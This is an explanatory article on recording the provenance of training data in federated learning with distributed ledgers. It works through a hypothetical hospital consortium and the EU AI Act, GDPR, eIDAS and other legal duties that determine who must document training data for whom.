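# Recording where training data came from in collaborative machine learning: distributed ledgers and legal duties along the AI value chain

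## Collaborative learning, data provenance and distributed ledgers

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how people changed, combined and used it. For a machine-learning model, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, provenance covers which examples went into training, who supplied them and on what terms. A developer that keeps every example on its own servers can find this information in its own files. In federated learning the developer can't do this, because each participant trains on its own data and shares only model updates, which a server combines into one model. Since 2019 researchers have proposed recording the provenance of such models on a distributed ledger, an append-only record shared by several parties, who each hold a copy and agree on each addition. The most common kind is a blockchain.

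### Three hospitals and one training round

In a hypothetical consortium, hospitals A, B and C each hold 5,305 chest X-rays and want a classifier that sorts such images into four groups. A software company coordinates the training, and a device maker will sell the finished classifier in the EU under its own name. The figures come from *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, in which Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated three hospitals by mixing 21,220 public X-ray images and dividing them evenly among three clients and a test set.

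| X-rays | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,553 | 2,580 | 2,536 |
| COVID-19 | 947 | 885 | 919 |
| Lung opacity | 1,469 | 1,513 | 1,490 |
| Pneumonia | 336 | 327 | 360 |
| Total | 5,305 | 5,305 | 5,305 |

The three columns look alike only because the experimenters shuffled the images first. Real hospitals differ a good deal more.

The hospitals could in principle copy all their data to one server, but medical data falls under a stricter legal regime than most personal data. A single hospital may also see few patients with a given disease. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives both as reasons for federated learning in healthcare in *Federated Learning* (2025).

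A training round is one cycle of local training, sending of updates and combination into a new shared model. It begins when the coordinator sends all three hospitals the same model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. Hospital A runs its X-rays through the model, compares the answers with the diagnoses on file, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the errors. B and C do the same with their own images. Each hospital then sends back its new parameters, or just the changes to them, and keeps the X-rays. The coordinator averages what it receives, number by number:

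$$w_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(w_A + w_B + w_C)$$

If a parameter is now 0.42 in Hospital A, 0.48 in B and 0.36 in C, its value in the shared model becomes the average, 0.42. When datasets differ in size, the usual method weights each hospital by its number of images, which gives the same result here. The coordinator sends out the new model and the next round starts. Lo and colleagues ran ten rounds, with three local training passes in each.

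### Why the origin of the data is hard to show

The coordinator has handled every version of the model but has not seen any of the X-rays. It cannot tell from the value 0.42 what Hospital C trained on. C might have used all 5,305 images or only half of them, and the images might have come from its own patients or from the internet. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning* (Wang and Hu, 2021), a survey of the field, lists clients that report false results or train on partial data among the method's persistent weaknesses. Some consortia also use secure aggregation, in which a server computes the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any single update, so the coordinator cannot even tell which hospital's contribution looks odd.

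The hospitals are no better placed to check the training data. If a patient moved from A to B, both might hold the same scan. A routine search for duplicates would find it if all the images were in one place. The EDPS observes that in a federated setting nobody can compare one source against another or check the training data as a whole, and that even the credibility of each source may be hard to establish. In the same document, the EDPS counts each organisation's continued control over access to its own data as a gain for accountability. That is fair, but each hospital gains this only for its own data, and the device maker doesn't gain it at all.

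The device maker is responsible for the product. The EU AI Act calls it the provider, the party that places the system on the market under its own name, and it will have to answer questions about training data it has never seen. Lo and colleagues note that users of such a model cannot check whether the hospitals supplied genuine X-rays, and if the model performs badly, they cannot tell whose contribution is responsible. The same difficulty arises when someone asks for the deletion of their data under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. As *FedPoP* (2025) points out in arguing for proofs of participation, the service provider must first find out whether the client in question took part in training at all.

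### Hashes and signatures

The technical remedies rely on the hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. Many ledgers use a hash function called SHA-256, described in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018). It turns an input of nearly any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the character "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, with no visible relation between them. Finding two files with the same hash would take about $2^{128}$ attempts on average. Yaga and colleagues calculate that this would take the entire Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, about 36 trillion years.

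So Hospital A can hash the archive holding its 5,305 X-rays and share the resulting 64 characters instead of the images. Two years later, an auditor with permission to see the archive can hash it again and compare the values, which will match only if the files are identical byte for byte. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, because removing one patient or re-saving one image in a newer format would each produce a completely different value. A hospital that wants to use the hash later must therefore keep the exact files.

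A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. Hospital A holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Its software signs the statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign as Hospital A. Readers also need separate evidence that the public key belongs to Hospital A, such as a certificate from an organization that checked who owns it.

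Signed hashes sent by email would meet some of the consortium's needs, but a shared ledger makes it difficult to backdate or discard statements. With email alone, Hospital A could sign a second, different statement next year and give it an earlier date, and an auditor who saw only the second would not know about the first. The device maker could also discard a statement that had become inconvenient.

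### Linked blocks, copies and agreement

A blockchain groups signed entries into blocks. Each block's header contains a timestamp, a hash that covers the block's entries (often the top of a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes) and the hash of the previous block's header. Suppose block 12 holds Hospital B's description of its dataset, and B later changes that description. The hash of block 12's header changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 13. If B updates block 13 to match, the hash of that block's header changes too, so B must also update block 14 and every later block.

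A computer can quickly repair a whole chain if nothing slows it down, so the links protect very little when one party has the only copy. B's main obstacle is that hospitals A and C, the coordinator and the device maker each run a node (a computer with its own full copy of the ledger), and their copies still contain the original entry.

The nodes need a rule, called the consensus mechanism, for which node adds the next block and when the others accept it. Bitcoin, which is open to anybody, makes would-be publishers race to solve a computationally demanding puzzle, since otherwise one person could pose as thousands of nodes and outvote everybody else. Five organisations that know one another do not need this puzzle. They can take turns, vote, or let approved nodes publish under their own identities. Lo and colleagues used the last method, with a new block every five seconds. The classic voting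 protocols that withstand dishonest nodes need more than three times as many nodes in total as dishonest ones, so a network of five can tolerate one.

Only admitted, identified parties can write to a permissioned ledger. Yaga and colleagues compare this kind of ledger to a company's intranet, and an open ledger like Bitcoin's to the public internet. The choice of ledger also affects who can read the entries. Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli (2020) built the system in *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* for Ethereum, a public blockchain, and accepted that anyone could read the descriptions of the datasets. Hospitals would probably not accept this, but a permissioned ledger can keep outsiders from reading the entries.

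That privacy comes at a cost which promotional accounts tend to leave out. Most publications describe blockchains as immutable, and Yaga and colleagues answer that this is "not strictly true". On a permissioned network the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks by legitimate means. If all five members agreed to rewrite Hospital B's entry, their five copies would match perfectly, and an auditor who had kept no copy or hash from before the change would have nothing to compare them with. The ledger protects the members against each other far better than it protects outsiders against the members. (A transparency log, an append-only log kept by one operator, comes at the problem from the other side, since its design lets outsiders detect deleted or altered entries.)

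Many ledgers can also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. Every node that executes a contract must reach the same result from the same input, so the contract cannot fetch outside data itself; someone has to submit it. In the registry that Lo and colleagues wrote, a hospital submits one value for its data version and one for its local model. The contract stores the pair under the hospital's ledger address, numbers it, and has no function for changing it afterwards. A stricter contract could reject any model entry that names no dataset, but no contract on the ledger could inspect the X-rays themselves.

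### The proposal and where it came from

In the basic proposal, the X-rays stay in the hospitals, the models stay on ordinary servers, and a shared ledger records their hashes with signed descriptions of who registered each item, when, and which earlier datasets and models it came from. Anyone entitled to see a file can hash it and compare the result with the ledger. Size is as good a reason for this division as privacy. Lo and colleagues tried keeping whole models on the blockchain and found them too large to upload and download every round. The coordinator continues averaging as before. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, consider this combination of a central server for training and a ledger for audit particularly suitable for consortia whose members already have working relationships and whose regulators demand audit trails.

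The underlying techniques are older than this application. Yaga and colleagues trace the signed chain of records to 1991, and its use for electronic cash to the Bitcoin paper of 2008. In 2017, *ProvChain*, by Liang, Shetty and colleagues, applied the technique to files in cloud storage. According to the project's web page, Old Dominion University's *Data Provenance Assurance using Blockchain*, the software collects every operation a user performs on a file and anchors a hashed record of it in a blockchain transaction. It also hashes the user's identifier. An auditor can later use a receipt to retrieve the transaction and check the history.

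ProvChain tracks one file at a time, whereas a trained model descends from many files in several organisations. Sarpatwar and colleagues (2019) address this in *Towards Enabling Trusted Artificial Intelligence via Blockchain*, a chapter by IBM researchers. Different organisations often curate the data, train the model and use it, and the organisation using the model needs to know what the other two did. Their scheme distinguishes datasets, operations and models, and they worked through its use in federated learning. Lüthi and colleagues, who built on the scheme, found it too narrow. Every operation had to end in a model, so a step that turned one dataset into another, such as removing names from X-rays, was not recorded. Their version lets any dataset, operation or model be the parent of another.

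At the end of 2019, few studies closely integrated AI with distributed ledgers. *On the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Distributed Ledger Technology* (Pandl, Thiebes and colleagues, 2020) searched six databases that December and found 2,411 articles, of which 32 did so. Many of the articles excluded at the last stage were about cryptocurrency price prediction or trading. New designs are still appearing. *AuditFL* (October 2026) proposes a contract-backed clearing layer for federated learning that is open to outside participants.

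### Unaltered, true, lawful

Suppose Hospital B's ledger entry gives a hash and describes 5,305 chest X-rays from its own patients, with consent to research on file. The ledger supports the claim that this record has not been altered, but it does not itself show that the record is true or that the hospital obtained the data lawfully. People often treat these three claims as one.

Even there, the support depends on what is hashed. In the design by Lo and colleagues, the client hashes a data version consisting of a timestamp and the size of the data, then uploads the hash. Hospital B could swap its X-rays for other images of the same total size, and the entry would still match. If the client hashed the images themselves, the entry would no longer match after a swap.

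Whether the entry is true depends on what happened at the hospital. Hospital B could hash one archive and train on another, or a faulty scanner could have put the wrong dates on a thousand images before they were hashed. Yaga and colleagues call this the oracle problem: a ledger can store what people and sensors report, but there may be no way to tell from the ledger alone whether those reports match events. Every digital system has this weakness, as they note, but few other systems have a reputation for making records trustworthy. Wang and Hu, for instance, list as a merit of combining blockchain with federated learning that unreliable data "can be filtered out". This filtering is a separate check on model updates before the server combines them, which a consortium has to design and run itself.

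Whether training on a file is lawful depends on facts that the file itself does not show, such as how it was acquired and why it is held. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a US court held on 23 June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A pirated e-book can be byte-for-byte identical to a purchased copy and so have the same hash. A hospital that may hold an X-ray to treat a patient does not automatically have permission to train a commercial product on it. The EDPS states that federated learning does not exempt anyone from data protection law, and that the local training at each hospital needs its own valid legal basis.

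Copying a licence label onto the ledger would not settle the matter either. Labels on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, are self-reported. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traces these labels through AI supply chains, treats them as what practitioners see, not as the underlying legal status. Licence terms can also be lost between a dataset and the models trained on it. An audit in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 27.59% of these dataset-to-model links preserved the dataset's notices. For Hospital B, the evidence would be its consent forms, its contracts with the other members and any approval from its ethics committee, all of which somebody would have to read.

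## Which laws call for a record of training data

Consent forms and contracts help an auditor only if somebody kept them, and no single law requires all five members of the consortium to do so. In the EU, the AI Act places most of the burden on the device maker, as provider, and the GDPR places a separate burden on each hospital. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the device maker's main duties under the AI Act do not apply yet, and a proposal now before the European Parliament could move them into a different law.

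### The 2026 amendment and the consortium's deadline

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its documentation duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body.

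The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national enforcement authorities not being ready on time.

The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates Parliament's position on this amendment to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The European Parliament (2026) also gives 16 June for its position, but the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Commentary from the spring, such as the law firm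 Taylor Wessing's (2026) on the provisional agreement, describes a draft. Readers who want to check a particular article can use Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the additions and deletions in the Act's text.

The consortium's classifier is high-risk through Annex I. Under the Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa. A device in that class needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The high-risk duties therefore apply to the device maker from 2 August 2028.

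That date could come earlier if the classifier is sold for triaging emergency patients. Annex III also covers such triage systems, so the classifier would be high-risk by both routes. Under the amended Article 43(3), the assessment procedure for devices would then apply, but the article doesn't settle which date applies. It would be cautious to plan for December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a device maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, possibly indefinitely, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendment doesn't specify how that test applies to a machine learning model whose parameters change with every training round. Providers of systems meant for public authorities, which may well include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

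The Commission may also narrow these duties before they apply. A new Article 2(13) gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Annex I systems, on the ground that a product law already protects people equally well. Those articles contain nearly all of the Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems.

A pending Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would then update the safety requirements in device law to reflect the AI Act. Devices would move from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where Articles 10, 11 and 18 do not apply directly. The July amendment made that move for machinery but not for devices. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, therefore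 reminded developers that the Act's requirements still apply to them directly.

RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council must also agree before the rules change. Since the replacement rules would draw on the AI Act, a device maker that starts collecting the Article 10 information now is unlikely to waste the effort. It also has little choice about timing, because if training takes place in 2027 and sales begin in September 2028, the file must describe what the hospitals did in 2027.

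### What Article 10 asks about the data

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow suitable data governance practices for its training, validation and testing datasets. Article 10(2)(b), which bears most directly on provenance, covers how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Hospital B's radiologists took their X-rays to diagnose patients, so the device maker has to find out that diagnosis was the original purpose and that training a commercial classifier came later.

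The same paragraph also covers preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind the data, and whether the provider has enough suitable data. It requires a search for biases and gaps. For Hospital B, that means knowing whether the label "pneumonia" came from a radiologist, a billing code or another program.

Article 10(3) adds that the datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provider can meet this standard with a combination of datasets, which helps a federated project. Hospital C's data can come mostly from elderly patients if Hospitals A and B supply enough data from younger ones. But someone has to add up the figures across all three. The hospitals together hold 1,023 pneumonia images out of 15,915, about 6%, and the device maker would need to explain why that is enough.

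Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. This is largely fair for training data, because the amendment left the list in Article 10(2) unchanged. But it moved the rules on sensitive data for bias checks from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and opened them to more organisations.

Article 4a contains a record-keeping duty for providers that use special categories of personal data, as defined in the GDPR, to detect and correct bias. For example, the device maker may use data on ethnicity to check whether the classifier performs worse for one ethnic group only if nothing else, including synthetic data, would work. Its GDPR records must state why the use was strictly necessary and why other data would not do. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when their retention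 period ends, whichever comes first. Other parties may not access the data, which seems to favour checks inside each hospital over sending the data to the device maker.

### Technical documentation and its retention

Article 10 regulates what a provider does with data. Article 11 requires the provider to record this in technical documentation, which it must draw up before selling the system and keep up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including descriptions of the training datasets with "information about their provenance, scope and main characteristics". The provider must also explain how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how people labelled them. If it built on a third party's pre-trained model, it must describe how it used or modified that model.

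Annex IV requires only a general description of each dataset, so a few accurate pages on each hospital's archive could meet much of this requirement. It does not require an entry for every image or training round, and a consortium that records every round does so for its own reasons, such as tracing a fault. The annex is stricter about test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.

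The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the Annex IV elements on a simplified form. The Commission still has to produce that form, and notified bodies will have to accept it. For a medical device, the provider puts the AI Act and device-law material into a single file.

The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. Annex VII to the Act, parts of which apply to devices through Article 43(3), gives it full access to the training, validation and testing datasets when its task requires this, remotely if appropriate. A list of hashes would not be enough, so the hospitals would have to let the assessors look at X-rays, and the device maker needs the hospitals' agreement long before the assessment. If the data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system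 before applying again, which for the consortium means new training rounds at all three hospitals.

The designation process may also cause delays. The amended article requires existing notified bodies for medical devices to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the duties begin. Team-NB warned that its members might need entirely new designations.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the notified body's decisions and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. Device law also sets a ten-year period (15 years for implants), but it starts when the manufacturer sells the last device covered by the declaration. If the device maker sells the classifier from October 2028 to October 2034, the AI Act period could end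 as early as October 2038, counting from the first sale. The device-law period would run until October 2044, when a dataset description that Hospital A wrote in 2027 would be 17 years old.

National health law, rather than either of these periods, governs how long hospitals keep the X-rays themselves. In Germany, for example, the period for an adult's diagnostic X-ray is ten years, so a hospital could lawfully delete a 2024 image ten years before the device file expires. The file would still contain the image's hash, but there would be no image to check it against. Ordinary retention schedules will not prevent this, so the consortium has to decide whether it has grounds under the GDPR to keep the archive longer.

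A provider that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Smaller companies face the lower of the two figures in each case. A provider that gives authorities false information about Hospital B's data could therefore be fined even if nobody altered the record.

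### Why Article 12 is about something else

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, headed "Record-keeping", requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Vendors often cite it as a reason to log training data, but the purposes it gives all concern a system already in use: spotting situations that create a risk, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping users monitor operation.

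For the classifier, a typical log entry would show that software version 2.1 received an image at 14:02 on 10 March 2029 and returned "pneumonia". It would not describe Hospital B's archive. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas technical documentation must be kept for ten years. The shorter period suggests that Article 12 is not the Act's provenance rule.

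The requirement that logs help identify substantial modifications gives the vendors' reading some support, since retraining after sale could be such a modification. Article 12 covers an entry recording that version 2.2 replaced version 2.1, but the origin of the images used to train version 2.2 belongs in the technical documentation.

### Standards that would give the detail

The law leaves much open, such as how detailed a description of provenance has to be. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, should fill in these details. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits its reference for publication in the Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it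 meets the requirements the standard covers.

The bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their boards agreed in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. By 21 October 2026, only one had become a harmonised standard under the Act.

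That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October after the Commission published its reference. These two events explain why CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July while Parliament's timeline puts publication in October. Quality management under the Act includes procedures for acquiring, labelling and storing data, so EN 18286 is relevant to the device maker, but it does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 10.

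The draft for that purpose is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its scope as creating and managing datasets, including design choices, collection and preparation, with measures of characteristics such as representativeness and completeness. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version has separate parts on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance (including retiring a dataset) and use. Poisoned data, which someone has tampered with to corrupt a model, appear under both raw data and annotations.

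Davenport also asked how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The 2026 amendment carried that phrase into Article 4a without defining it, so the question is still open.

The consortium can use prEN 18284 as a checklist until it is finished, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity. Buyers of compliance tools may confuse the draft with CEN/CLC/TR 18115, a published technical report with a similar title. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), the entry for that report from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as an overview of AI-related standards with a focus on data and links it to no directive or regulation. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, the responsible committee still has 35 standards under development.

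### Public summaries of training data

The duties described so far produce files that authorities can inspect. Article 53 also requires publication, but only for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks (the large language models behind chatbots are an example). The consortium's classifier is not a general-purpose model, so this requirement does not apply to it.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the type and provenance of the training data and how they obtained and selected the data. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. For models released before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

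The summary follows a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The first part gives general facts about the provider and the model, and the size of the training data in broad ranges. The second part lists sources by type: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, content scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped content, the provider names the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The last part explains how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary does not list individual works, so a photographer could learn that a provider scraped a site but not whether it used a particular picture.

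The Act sets no general retention period for this documentation. Non-EU providers must appoint a representative who keeps a copy for ten years, and companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice promise to keep theirs just as long.

If the device maker started from another company's general-purpose model, that company would still be responsible for the training data summary. The summary would also be a poor substitute for the information in Annex IV, since a list of web domains shows little about which chest X-rays the model had already been trained on.

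California's AB 2013 resembles Article 53 but covers generative AI. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law also applies to systems released since 2022. The documentation must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected and first used the data. The law sets no retention period.

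AB 2013 does not cover the consortium because its product classifies images rather than generating them. A generative tool intended only for a hospital's own medical staff would probably not be covered either, since the law's definition of "members of the public" excludes them.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling left the duty in place without finally deciding whether the law is constitutional. A developer that wants to protect its sources still has to decide how general its "high-level summary" can be.

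Under Article 19 of China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, and its labelling rules, when a regulator inspects it. The provider therefore needs to keep records of these details whether or not it publishes them.

### The hospitals' duties under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Each hospital is the controller for its own X-rays, and the software company and the device maker may share that role, depending on how the consortium makes decisions. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), a controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, including lawfulness and limits on purpose and storage. If the regulator asks why Hospital B could use patients' scans for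 training, the hospital therefore bears the burden of proof, and showing that nobody objected is not enough.

Several articles specify the proof required. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities that lists the purposes, the categories of patients and data, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates. Small organisations are sometimes exempt, but not if they process health data. If Hospital B relies on consent, it must be able to show that each patient gave it. Before using health data on a large scale, the controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing and assesses its risks.

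Two further provisions directly concern where data came from. A controller that obtained personal data from someone other than the patient must tell the patient the source (Article 14), and must provide any available information about the source when the patient asks (Article 15). If Hospital A got 400 of its scans from a clinic it took over, it needs to know which scans those are. The Article 14 duty has exceptions, including one for research where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

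The GDPR sets no retention period for any of these records. A hospital has to keep them for as long as it may need to justify the processing, and the justification for training can be questioned years later, while the device is still on sale.

### Duty, duty-holder and evidence

| Duty | Duty-holder | Evidence needed | Start and retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance (AI Act, Article 10) | Device maker | Origin, collection method and original purpose for each hospital's data; preparation steps; checks for bias and gaps | 2 August 2028 |
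| Technical documentation (AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Device maker | Dataset descriptions with provenance; dated and signed test reports | 2 August 2028; ten years after the system reaches the market |
| Device documentation (Medical Devices Regulation) | Device maker | Technical file, declaration of conformity, certificates | In force; ten years after the last device reaches the market |
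| Logs of the running system (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Device maker; hospitals that use the device | Automatic event logs | 2 August 2028; at least six months |
| Accountability (GDPR) | Each hospital; any other controller | Legal basis, processing record, impact assessment, consent where relied on | May 2018; no fixed period |
| Training-data documentation and summary (AI Act, Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; public summary on the Commission's template | 2 August 2025; no general period |
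| Training-data disclosure (California, AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Web page covering twelve items | 1 January 2026; no fixed period |
| Explanation on inspection (China, interim measures) | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Sources, scale and types of data; labelling rules | August 2023; no fixed period |

For other high-risk systems, those under Annex III, the AI Act duties in the table start on 2 December 2027.

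For facts that only the hospitals know, the device maker can turn to Article 25, which requires written agreements with suppliers.

### Whether any law requires or favours a ledger

None of the duties in the table requires a distributed ledger, a blockchain or even a hash. The AI Act requires the provider to keep documents available to the authorities, and the GDPR requires a written record, which may be electronic. A well-run document system with backups would satisfy either.

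The eIDAS Regulation, the EU law on electronic signatures and similar services, gives some ledgers an advantage as evidence. Under rules added in 2024, courts presume that the entries in a "qualified" electronic ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. If Hospital B's entry were in such a ledger, anyone who claimed it was backdated would have to prove it. The definition does not require several parties to hold copies, so a ledger with a single operator can qualify.

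The consortium's own ledger would not get this benefit, because a qualified ledger must be managed by one or more qualified trust service providers, companies that national authorities supervise for this purpose. Hospitals and device makers are not normally among them. A court could not reject the consortium's ledger merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the members would have to convince the court that it is reliable.

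They could also get most of the advantage without a ledger. Under the same regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic time stamp shows the right date and time and that the stamped data have not changed. A qualified electronic seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature, supports a similar presumption about where a document came from. Each hospital could seal and time-stamp its dataset description and email it to the device maker. This would not establish the order of all the entries or whether one is missing.

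Some US states have passed evidence rules for blockchain records. Vermont, for example, presumes that a record properly verified through a blockchain is authentic, but the presumption does not cover the truthfulness, validity or legal status of its contents. However, a patient's right to erasure under the GDPR is hard to reconcile with a ledger whose records nobody can delete.

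## Who must give information to whom along the value chain

The device maker has to document facts about the X-rays that, for the most part, only the hospitals know. Article 25 of the AI Act, headed "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", determines who counts as the provider when a system changes hands. It also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information they will share. It applies to the device maker from August 2028, as do the other duties for high-risk systems. The article does not mention federated learning, so the consortium has to work out who fills which role.

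### How an organisation becomes the provider

A company can be the provider without building or selling anything itself. The definition in Article 3, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, also covers an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. The definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a company that gives a system away can still be its provider.

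The role of provider can also pass to an organisation that did not help develop the original system. According to the amended text of *Article 25* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a distributor becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system already on sale, although its contract with the original maker may allocate the obligations differently. Hospital B would become the provider if it bought the finished classifier and substantially modified it, for example by retraining it on its own patients' data in a way the device maker had not foreseen in its assessment. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would also become a provider, because it would have given a high-risk purpose to a system that was not previously high-risk.

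Modification is the hardest of these cases to judge. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that it is still unclear when someone who modifies a model or system becomes a provider, partly because EU rules do not clearly define an AI model. Hospital B should consult the device maker before retraining anything.

Once the role has passed, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific by requiring the first provider to hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. If Hospital B became the provider, it could therefore receive the dataset descriptions that Hospitals A and C had written for the device maker. A provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying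 that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but the device maker can't use this exception because its classifier is high-risk from the start.

Article 25(3) covers AI inside other products. If the classifier were a safety component of an X-ray machine and the machine's manufacturer sold both under its own name, the manufacturer would be the provider.

### The written agreement with suppliers

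Article 25(4) applies to any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for use in a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. They must base these terms on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The article does not prescribe a form, a list of fields or a deadline.

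The 2026 amendment added the words "AI model". During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that Parliament officials had reached a provisional deal to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final article covers models but contains no penalty of its own, so the contract is the device maker's more dependable remedy against an uncooperative supplier.

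Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If the software company averages the hospitals' updates with an open-source library, the library's developers don't have to give the device maker any information. It is less clear whether the developer of a pre-trained chest X-ray model with an open licence is exempt. The amendment lists AI models separately from components, but the exception still mentions components and not models, so a strict reader could conclude that the developer is not exempt. Either way, the device maker's own file must cover the model, so an open model with poor documentation may end up costing more than a paid one with good records.

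Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and other confidential information when organisations share information under paragraphs 2 and 3. It does not mention paragraph 4, so suppliers depend mainly on Recital 88 for this protection, which explains the article but is not binding. The agreement should therefore include its own confidentiality terms.

### Who is the provider of a jointly trained model?

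Federated learning splits control between the server operator and the participants. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) considers whether this makes all of them providers. The hospitals decide which images to use, how to store them and whether to process them further before training. The software company, which operates the server, controls the model. At first glance, both the hospitals and the company meet the definition of a provider.

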